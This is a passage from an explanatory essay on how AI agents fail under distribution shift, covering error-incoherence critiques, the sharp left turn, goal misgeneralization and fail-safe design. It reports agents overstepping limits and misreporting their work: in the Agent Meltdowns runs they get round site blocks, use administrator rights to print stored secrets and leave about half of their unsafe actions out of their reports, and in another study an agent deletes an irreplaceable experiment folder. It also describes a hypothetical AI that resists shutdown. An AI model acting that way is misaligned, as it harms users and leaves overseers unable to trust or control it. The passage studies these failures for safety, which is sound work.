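The simplest version uses squared distances. For a question with four options, the first of which is correct, the correct answer is the list *y* = (1, 0, 0, 0). The model's answer in one run is a list *f*, with a 1 for the option it chose and 0 for the others, and *m* is the average of *f* over all runs. The squared distance between two lists is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Error is the average squared distance from *f* to *y*, bias² is the squared distance from *m* to *y*, and variance is the average squared distance from *f* to *m*.

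A wrong answer differs from the correct one in two places, so its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that guesses evenly among the four options is wrong three-quarters of the time, so its error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a bias² of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The remaining 0.75 is variance, which is half the error, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.5.

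| Behaviour on one question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always halts, counted as a fifth, wrong outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 8 of 9 runs, with one wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Right in 1 of 9 runs, with the same wrong answer in the other 8 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

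A model that always halts gets the same score as one that always makes the same mistake. In Hägele and colleagues' software tasks, a run that reached the time limit counted as having left the code unchanged, so an agent that did nothing in every run would fail the same tests each time and have an error-incoherence of zero. A robot that smashes the vase every morning and one that stops every morning would also both score zero, although the owner would presumably prefer the one that stops.

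The last two rows also show that error-incoherence can rise when a model is right more often. If a model is wrong in a share *q* of runs and always gives the same wrong answer, its error is 2*q* and its variance is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *q*, which equals its accuracy.

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this definition is far from the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it rarely errs. The definition would also class a broken model that gives the same output to every input as fully coherent. One commenter added that an orca civilisation would be safer next to nematodes than humans, even if nematodes are the more coherent species.

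Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would still be in a much better position than one with mostly consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to persist across runs or over time. Another member of the team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* and revised their blog post to explain that the measure does not cover how often a model errs or how consistent its successful runs are.

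The new name is better, but Sohl-Dickstein's reply does not fully answer the objection. Variance between runs does not show what happens within one run, and a robot that competently pursues a different wrong goal each day would have high variance.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on models that are now well behind the best, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. They also answered questions about their own attitudes to topics such as being shut down. Finally, they repaired real software in the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests each repaired program passed.

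Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. For the academic questions, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects differences between the prompts rather than chance. When the researchers took 100 samples per question from o3-mini, their overall estimates stabilized after about 30 samples.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more before answering and as they took more actions in the software tasks. In one extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

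To check whether longer reasoning was simply a sign of a harder question, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. On GPQA, accuracy differed little between the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Dividing attempts at the software tasks by number of actions gave a similar result.

A critic on LessWrong offered another explanation for this result. For many questions, a short argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, no matter who was reasoning. The correlation still holds, but the experiment does not show that models lose coherence as they run.

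Another of the study's results also suggests that reasoning length does not directly cause incoherence. When the researchers allowed a model more reasoning, its performance improved and its error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made errors less consistent, a larger allowance should have raised error-incoherence. Perhaps a model that spontaneously reasons for unusually long is having trouble with that attempt, while a larger allowance gives it more chances to notice its mistakes.

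Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction from much earlier, or never look for information that one question would have supplied. It may also consider everything relevant and still make a bad judgement. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the increase with length, and proposed testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for information, and seeing which failures remain.

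These distinctions matter for safety because an agent that has lost track of an instruction may still be highly skilled. A coding agent that forgets it was told to leave a database alone could delete the database efficiently. If it forgets in only some runs, the error will appear as variance, even though each deletion is carried out competently. Consistent bad judgement would instead appear as bias.

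Hägele and colleagues also tested *ensembling*, or averaging several attempts. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell. For the model in the table that guesses evenly, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03, although the model would be no better at picking the right answer. The researchers note that ensembling is difficult for agents that act in the world, because actions are often irreversible.

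### The effect of model size

If the hot mess theory is right, larger models should make less consistent errors, but the results for language models were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in their study spent reasoning about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. On the easier questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest group, it tended to rise in Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

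*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the study's abstract emphasised the exceptions. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth, and the increases in Qwen3 look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size show a clear increase. But those two are his 2023 survey and an experiment with small, specially built models, so neither measures errors in the language models people use.

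Graham and colleagues found a more serious problem when they re-examined the data. The study's main results use a version of the measure based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This version averages the answers by multiplying probabilities, so the average almost coincides with the model's most common answer. When each run produces a single choice, error-incoherence is therefore approximately (1 − *c*)/(1 − *g*), where *c* is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and *g* is the share that give the correct answer.

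When the most common answer is correct, *c* equals *g* and the score is close to 1. A model that is right in eight of nine runs scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine runs scores 0.125. Larger models are right more often, so their scores can rise even if they change their answers less.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same three families on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: how spread out the answers were, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the model's most common answer, and how often a model missed a question that it usually got right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. On this evidence, larger language models are more consistent, and the apparent increase in incoherence comes mainly from how the study calculated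 it.

This criticism applies less strongly to the result for reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so a score that tends to rise with accuracy should have fallen on those questions, but it rose. The problem is also less severe because the leading models in that comparison gave a probability for each option instead of a single choice.

The experiment with specially built models asked whether a network first learns what to aim for or how to get there reliably. The researchers wrote an ordinary optimisation program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

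*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is a position described by four numbers, *b* is the lowest point, and *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. The program produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the program's next step from the current position. In the test, each network started from 4,096 positions and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

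Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. The smallest networks wandered off course and then got stuck, which kept their variance low and shows that an agent can lose its skill without becoming erratic.

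The critical blog post objects that the small networks had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is no evidence of what a capable system would be inclined to do. This seems right, since a network that gets stuck in the wrong place is not trying to reach it. "Variance" also has a different meaning here. The networks always took the step they rated most likely, so repeated runs from the same position would have followed the same path, and the variance must come from differences between starting positions.

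### What this shows about unfamiliar conditions

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs determinedly pursuing a goal they weren't trained to pursue. If so, agents might already tend to fail incoherently outside their training distribution. The experiments did not test this, because they varied the difficulty and length of tasks without deliberately taking the models outside that distribution.

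They also gave the models few chances to show a proxy goal. In an ordinary science test, a model whose goal is to give correct answers and one whose goal is to produce whatever earned reward in training will usually choose the same option. The share of situations that distinguish the two goals, earlier called β, was therefore probably low. The researchers do not think the training objectives for their tasks differed meaningfully from the intended ones. They say consistent errors could come to dominate where the objectives do differ.

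Where experimenters did separate the intended goal from a proxy, errors were often very consistent. Some models, for example, learned to choose option A whatever the question. If such a model chose A in 94% of runs on a question whose answer was B, and B in the other 6%, its error-incoherence in the squared-distance version would be only 0.06. An agent that ran past the coin in every attempt at a CoinRun level would score zero. Both failures could occur even if the question were easy and the level short, so difficulty and length are poor substitutes for distribution shift.

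Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured bias and variance under distribution shift in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They trained copies of an image classifier on different portions of the same set of photographs, then tested them on corrupted versions of similar photographs. Most of the loss of accuracy came from higher bias, and variance rose relatively little, so the copies got worse largely by making the same mistakes.

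This counts against the idea that unfamiliar inputs naturally make a network erratic, but a classifier does not pursue a goal through a series of actions. Yang and colleagues also measured differences between separately trained networks, whereas error-incoherence concerns repeated runs of one model. Networks can differ from one another even when each is consistent across runs. The maze agents, for example, preferred different colours depending on their random seed, but each could still head efficiently for the object it preferred.

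Testing whether an agent loses its skill before its goal changes would require moving conditions gradually away from those in training. Each step would need a measure of how much skill the agent still had and whether its errors advanced some other goal. Error-incoherence measures neither of these.

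## Whether skills outlast goals when conditions change

A well-known argument in AI safety holds that an agent's skills usually survive a change of conditions better than its goal does. If so, *G*, the distance from training at which behaviour starts to fit a proxy goal, would normally be smaller than *S*, the distance at which the agent becomes too unskilled to cause serious harm on purpose. Designers who want agents to fail incoherently would then be working against this tendency.

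### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans likewise reached the Moon although evolution never selected their ancestors for rocket engineering. Soares calls this leap in capability the *sharp left turn* and predicts that the system will not stay aligned through it.

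He illustrates the prediction with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then its skills begin to apply far more widely. It keeps the good reasoning habits it learned, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but it stops accepting shutdown and tries to stay switched on.

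The argument is that skills outlast goals because accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost any goal, so many kinds of training produce them, and systems that lack them keep doing worse. Soares compares capability to an "attractor well", a state that systems slide into from many starting points. Many goals fit the same training record, as they did for the coffee robot, and no similar pressure moves the system towards the goal its designers intended. He adds that skill works against restraints, because a system that plans well will see that it cannot achieve its goal if someone turns it off.

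Soares summarises this position more than he defends it, and he admits it is awkward to test. He expects models to score increasingly well on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, so good scores do little to reassure him. Models have become far more capable since 2022 without the abrupt break he describes, which counts somewhat against the prediction, but he never said how much capability it would take.

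### Feedback on skills and on goals

Suppose the coffee robot has learned to assume that kettles contain water, because in training they always did. In a new kitchen the kettle is empty, so the cup stays empty too. A robot that can reason about its mistakes will notice this and fill the kettle. Suppose it has also learned to ignore vases, and it knocks one onto the floor but still makes the coffee on time. It may learn from the fragments that vases break, but it has no reason to think it made a mistake, because the fragments don't show that the owner minds.

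An owner's complaint is as much a part of the world as an empty kettle, but it changes the robot's goal only if the robot already wants to please its owner or if somebody retrains it. A robot that wants only to make coffee will treat an angry owner as just another possible interruption. The same difficulty arises if an agent considers revising its own goals, since it will judge any revision by the goals it has now.

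The objection still has some force. Designers may not need to instil every value correctly if they can instil a reliable wish to find out what people want. An agent with that wish would treat complaints as corrections, so feedback would improve how it treats vases much as it improves how it handles kettles. The hard part is instilling that wish robustly enough.

Defenders of the argument point to a similar asymmetry during training, where an imperfect setup is more likely to teach the right skills than the right goal. A simulated kitchen with slightly unrealistic physics will still teach a robot much about planning and moving. But a slightly wrong reward may teach it a wrong goal, and more training on that reward will not fix the error.

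Feedback cannot explain every case in which skills outlast goals. The CoinRun agent learned nothing after training, and its skill survived because the walls and monsters worked as before. The argument from feedback applies to agents that notice their mistakes and change course, and it is weaker for agents that do this poorly.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He drew on a passing remark in a paper on training language models that reward models usually generalise better than policies. A *reward model* is a learned system that scores outcomes, while a policy has to bring them about. Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than producing them, so an AI's grasp of what people value should generalise further beyond its training than its ability to act.

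Some of his evidence comes from engineering. Developers often make a reward model by adding one small layer to a large language model, and it works well with little training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small layer draws on everything the large model already represents. A more general reason comes from computer science, where checking a proof is typically much easier than finding one. But proof checking relies on an exact standard, which doesn't exist for judging how an owner feels about a vase.

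Millidge also appeals to human experience. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults often fail to achieve their aims, but he thinks this is seldom because they mistook a bad outcome for a good one.

His most useful point for designers is that a system uncertain whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. There is no equally simple rule for a system uncertain how to achieve something, because it must explore and guard against surprises in just the right way. Caution about values may therefore be much easier to achieve than competence, provided the system can detect when it is uncertain.

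Millidge adds large caveats to his argument. He does not fully understand how training instils values in an agent that acts partly by planning and partly by habit. He also accepts that a policy may find outcomes that a reward model wrongly scores highly, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, as he says it typically is in current systems. Christiano saw the same problem in searching every plan for the one with the best predicted score. A reward model may generalise well to ordinary new situations and still fail on the unusual ones that a skilled agent seeks out.

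The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Millidge is mainly concerned with whether an AI can tell what people would want, and Soares with whether it will act accordingly. An owner can object to a robot rewiring the house without knowing how to rewire a house. People have preferences about many things they cannot do themselves, so a robot that wants to respect those preferences has some guidance about actions that nobody taught it. The remaining dispute is over whether training can make it want to, and whether that motivation would last. An agent that makes discoveries and invents tools gives itself options that did not exist in training, so it creates its own distribution shift. Current agents cannot yet do much of this, so tests on them do not settle the dispute.

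Early results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* suggest that at least one way of instilling values has little effect in situations unlike the training material. OpenAI trained versions of a model on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between initial training on general text and final tuning. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training material, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar to it, and the two versions scored about the same on more realistic chat and agent tasks. This supports the view that trained values can be shallow, but it offers little support for the idea that bad goals take over, because the effect of the misaligned documents faded too.

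### The evolution analogy

Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which promoted fitness in the conditions of the time, but no desire for genetic fitness itself. Humans later became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

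Critics reply that evolution is a poor model of AI training because developers, unlike evolution, can state the intended goal in words that a language model understands, look inside the model, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it. Soares agrees that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had, but he is not hopeful about current proposals.

Another objection is that human abilities grew so quickly because of culture. People could pass on what they had learned, and each generation no longer had to start almost from nothing. Developers already train AI systems on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so these systems may not get the same jump. The usual answer is that people also judge new ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest, which is how they have kept moving away from ancestral conditions with much the same brains. An AI system that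 could do all this unaided might also keep changing its own circumstances, though perhaps over years rather than overnight.

Humans may not have failed by evolution's standard. There are billions of them, so their old desires have so far spread human genes quite well in very unfamiliar conditions. This is a single precedent with a disputed outcome, so it can show how skills might outlast goals, but we can't use it to estimate how often they will.

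### An agent with a separate world model and reward model

The argument is easier to examine in an agent whose skill and goal sit in different components. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe one that plans with two learned models:

transition model: *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

reward model: *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The transition model is the agent's model of how the world works, and it predicts the next state *s*ₜ from the previous state and the action taken there. The reward model predicts the reward *r*ₜ that state will bring. PlaNet, a system from 2018, uses both, along with a model that estimates the current state from past observations. At each step it generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each leads and the total reward along the way, and refines its plan based on these predictions.

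Suppose the coffee robot plans like this, and the owner's true reward is *R* = *c* − 5*b*, where *c* and *b* are again coffee made and vases broken. A change of conditions may damage either model. The figures below are invented. They assume that a robot with a damaged transition model makes no coffee but sometimes hits the vase by accident, and hits it more often when not trying to avoid it.

| Transition model | Reward model | Behaviour | *c* | Average *b* | *R* |
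|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Reaches round the vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damaged | Accurate | Fumbles | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Damaged | Ignores vases | Fumbles | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Accurate | Ignores vases | Sweeps the vase aside | 1 | 1 | −4 |

When the reward model is accurate, repairing the transition model raises *R* from −0.5 to 1. When the reward model omits vases, the same repair lowers *R* from −1 to −4, because the robot now carries out the wrong plan successfully. If a broken vase changes the reward by *w*, the repair lowers *R* whenever 1 + *w* is less than 0.2*w*, or when *w* is below −1.25. An owner who would give up a vase for a cup of coffee would still want the repair. Ngo and colleagues draw the general lesson that measures that usually improve generalisation may be useless or harmful when the agent has the wrong goal.

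This design also shows how experience can correct skills but not goals. After each movement, the robot can compare what happened with what its transition model predicted, and use the difference to improve that model. It can't check its reward model this way unless somebody tells it what the outcome was worth. A robot that keeps learning in its new kitchen without rewards from its owner will therefore tend to move from the third row of the table to the fourth.

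But the two models can also fail together. In PlaNet, both use the same estimate of the current state, so a change that corrupts this estimate, such as a badly misaligned camera, can disable both. A damaged transition model can also cause harm on its own. The planner picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick sequences whose results the model overestimates. A robot may then pour boiling water where the transition model wrongly predicts a cup will be.

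For an agent of this kind, making *S* smaller than *G* would mean that the transition model stops working, or the planner stops relying on it, wherever the reward model is no longer reliable. Alternatively, the reward model could follow Millidge's rule of assuming the worst and give low scores to states unlike those in training. Neither approach is directly available in most language-model agents, which have no separate reward model to adjust while they work. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could still represent outcomes and plan towards them internally, but they consider it an open question how far existing networks do this.

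### Software agents that run into errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested what software agents do when an ordinary error blocks a task. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated seven kinds of error. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. They defined an *accidental meltdown* as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error.

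Most runs used four agent systems: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and the HAL Generalist Agent. An agent system is software that lets a language model do things such as run commands and browse the web. The models included six from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5.4), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. A smaller pilot used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

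Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. In the 1,920 runs outside the pilot, the rate depended heavily on the error.

| Simulated error | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Website refuses further requests for now | 91.7% |
| File needs administrator rights | 89.4% |
| Local file is missing | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 80.0% |
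| Web address leads to nothing | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 14.4% |
| Script needs software that is not installed | 10.6% |

The errors triggered the behaviour. The 406 successful runs of the same tasks without errors contained one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. With an error, 66.8 of every 1,000 steps were unsafe, compared with 0.41 without one.

In one early trial, an agent running GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website. It wrote a program to guess other addresses, tried search engines and an internet archive, then found the researcher's GitHub account and downloaded every text file there. One contained a safety test with requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and the matter eventually reached campus security. In another run, an agent that lacked permission to read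 a file found it had administrator rights. It used them to print all the settings and passwords stored in its environment, including the value it wanted and an unrelated secret key.

The 65% figure is not a rate of serious harm. Advising the user to loosen a file's permissions can count as medium severity, and so can trying many alternative addresses for a missing file, which some users would welcome. In the administrator-rights test, the user had asked for the contents of the protected file, so an agent that used those rights could reasonably have thought it had permission. A language model did the grading, though it agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%.

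Agents left about half of their unsafe behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Many of the unsafe attempts failed, but agents also omitted 41% of those that succeeded. Opus 4.8 omitted less, 32% in the pilot, but its runs contained unsafe behaviour about as often as those of the other models.

More reasoning did not help when Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. They found unsafe behaviour at every level, and some kinds, such as getting round a website's restrictions or gaining extra privileges, generally became more common as effort increased. Five of the 13 kinds of behaviour also became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. The researchers ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5 and treat this trend as tentative. Still, we would expect it from the example of the planning robot, since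 better ways of getting round obstacles do more damage when nothing in the agent's aims rules them out.

Because runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, the team also calculated the effect of a crude way to stop agents, ending every run after a fixed number of steps. A limit of ten would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful runs without errors. A limit of three would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut short half of the successful runs. A step limit interrupts so many successful runs because it stops agents in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike.

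### A changed goal or persistence in the given one

Models that write software must have encountered thousands of missing files in training, so a missing file is barely a distribution shift if judged by inputs alone. But goal misgeneralization depends on how often situations separate the intended goal from a proxy. For these agents, the intended goal is something like "do the task by acceptable means, or say that you can't", and the proxy is "do the task". The two differ mainly when acceptable means are not enough. Jha and colleagues note that many agent benchmarks assume every task can be completed, and they think developers have optimised today's agents to finish tasks without teaching them enough about how to respond to obstacles. If training resembles the benchmarks, α, the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals, is small. The simulated errors bring β, the corresponding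 share in the test, close to one. Outsiders cannot check whether training resembles the benchmarks, because the companies do not publish their training tasks.

When the agents met an error, they were still looking for the file they had been asked to find. Jha and colleagues also tested a mode in Claude Code that keeps an agent working until it reaches the user's goal, and the number of unsafe behaviours rose from 39 to 52. In one of these runs, the agent noted that access to a website was blocked and stopped. The persistence mode then prompted it to continue, and it got round the block.

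The two errors that caused the least trouble fit the same explanation. In the test with missing software, the user asked whether a script had run successfully or what it had returned, so "no, it failed" was a complete answer. When a page arrived incomplete, the agent could still summarise part of it. Agents seem to behave much better when reporting a failure counts as doing the task. This is only suggestive, because the tests differ in other ways too, but it fits the finding that explicitly allowing agents to quit in the prompt can make them safer.

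Persistence and goal misgeneralization are compatible explanations. The coffee robot also keeps making coffee when it encounters a vase, and the new situation reveals that it never had the rest of the intended goal. The software agents may instead have the goal of using acceptable means but misjudge which means are acceptable, which would make the problem one of skill. The unreported actions are some evidence against this, since an agent that judged its methods acceptable would have little reason to hide them, although it might also have left them out for brevity.

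Whichever reading is right, the experiment is a one-sided test of whether skills outlast goals. As in the CoinRun tests, what the agents' skills depended on still worked, so the skills were unlikely to fail.

### First mistakes in long tasks

Skills have more opportunity to fail in longer tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through typed commands or analysed biological data. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, defined as a step that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any route to a solution.

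After the first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it by themselves in about one run in seven. In software repair, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Part of the difference is probably due to hard tasks, where any step is more likely to be wrong, but the pattern resembles the way errors compound in robots that learn by copying demonstrations.

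These results qualify the claim that reality corrects poor plans. Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages let them recover. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the feedback, but caution that their comparisons between types of task rest on smaller samples. Reality seems to correct skills only where feedback is clear and prompt. Without such feedback, an agent's skill may be less durable than Soares assumes.

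The agents' harmful actions were corrected even less. A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success because the automatic check covered only the assigned task.

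Sixty-five actions in 2,518 runs is a far lower rate than in *Agent Meltdowns*, which introduced an error into every run and counted milder behaviour as unsafe. The true number is uncertain because the audit's two AI judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else. Still, the low rate suggests that destructive actions are fairly rare when agents are doing ordinary work on long tasks.

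The agents that deleted files were partly coherent. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were running short of space or memory and cleared things away to keep going. Each of these actions served the task in a narrow sense, even if the run as a whole was going badly. They also required very little skill. An agent that can no longer repair a program can still delete it with a single command, so for agents with this kind of access, *S* may lie well beyond the point where they stop being useful.

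## Fail-safe design and the case for preferring breakdown

Engineers in older fields have long had to decide what a machine should do when part of it stops working. Their terms help separate cases where breakdown is safe from cases where it causes a different kind of harm.

### Safe states in engineering

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing serious harm, and a *fail-safe* design is one in which a fault moves the system into such a state. A lift brake works this way. Springs push the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the lift is travelling. If the power fails, the magnet switches off and the springs close the brake, stopping the lift. This requires no sensor to detect the power cut and no program to choose a response. The passengers may have to wait, but the lift can safely stay where it is.

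An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state without landing, which requires working controls and a pilot or autopilot able to land. Aircraft designers therefore make many systems *fail-operational*, so that they keep working after a fault, usually because a spare component takes over. For example, an autopilot landing in very thick fog must be able to finish the landing even if a component fails in the last few seconds, because the pilots would have no time to take over.

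*Graceful degradation* is a compromise in which a system gives up functions one at a time and keeps the most important ones longest. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, planned for five degraded states. Cruise (2024) included them in an engineering analysis it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
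|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs attention at some point | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits and return to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that makes the car drive worse | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
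| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

Each step down the table takes less skill but leaves the car in a worse place. Stopping in a traffic lane takes almost no skill, but someone may run into the car there.

A related idea in computer security is *fail-safe defaults*, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If the designers forget to grant a permission, a legitimate user will be refused and complain. In a system that grants access unless a rule forbids it, a forgotten prohibition can let an intruder in, and nobody may notice.

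A coffee robot built on this principle would touch only listed objects, so it would leave an unlisted vase alone. The list would not protect the vase if the robot mistook it for a mug. Refusal is also safe only when nobody urgently needs what the system refuses. A hospital computer that follows the principle may lock a doctor out of a patient's records during an emergency and contribute to a death.

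### The argument for breakdown

Langosco and colleagues give a short argument for preferring breakdown in learned agents. They suggest that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" than a loss of capability, because an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skills risks only accidents.

They support the claim about arbitrarily bad states with theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on what happens when a system optimises an incomplete measure of what somebody wants. As a toy example, suppose a robot in a remote house divides ten units of electricity between the coffee machine, which gets *x*, and the heating, which gets *y* = 10 − *x*. The owner's welfare is *U* = ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it falls without limit as either *x* or *y* approaches zero.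 The robot's proxy goal is to maximise *x*.

| Robot | *x* | *y* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| Pursues the proxy with little skill | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Pursues the proxy with more skill | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Pursues the proxy with more skill still | 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |
| Divides the power at random | varies | varies | 2.61 on average |

*U* has no lower limit here, so the owner is worse off each time the robot gets better at finding a little more power for coffee. The random robot does almost as well as the one with the intended goal. The random robot cuts the heating to 0.01 units or less in only one run in a thousand, while the skilled robots do so every time. The same pattern appeared in a real experiment, where the sphere-following agent collected penalties and scored far below random movement.

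Breakdown may also be easier to notice, as Sohl-Dickstein suggested of incoherence. An owner will call for a repair within a day if a robot makes no coffee, but may not realise for months that a robot making excellent coffee is slowly ruining something else. This is especially likely if the robot leaves the damage out of its reports, as the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* often did.

### Objections

Accidents can be as bad as anything an agent might do on purpose, as Paul Christiano accepted when he distinguished benign from malign failures. The harm depends mainly on what the agent controls. Random signals sent to a coffee machine are a nuisance, but sent to the steering of a lorry they would probably injure someone within minutes. The random robot in the table did well because most ways of dividing the electricity are tolerable. In heavy traffic or an operating theatre, most random movements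 are harmful, so the comparison could easily go the other way.

People also need time to act on what they notice. If a robot jerks about for a minute before doing any harm, its owner can unplug it, but if it throws a kettle straight away, the owner has no chance to prevent it. When many agents fail at once, there may be too few people to attend to them all.

Stopping partway through a task can cause harm that finishing it or never starting it would have avoided. If a robot freezes while pouring water, the water keeps running. A software agent that loses its skill while moving a database may have deleted the old copy without completing the new one. Repairing the damage usually takes the skills the agent has just lost.

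Another difficulty is that recognising what people want is itself a skill. If a misty camera stops the coffee robot from telling a hand from a tea towel, the robot will behave as if it did not care about scalding people. Damage that brings *S* closer may therefore bring *G* closer too.

The most serious problem is that reaching a safe state often takes skill. The lift needs none, because springs stop it. A car on a motorway has to find a gap, change lanes and stop on the hard shoulder, and an aircraft has to land. An agent that loses all its skills at the same distance from its training distribution also loses the ones it needs to reach a safe state.

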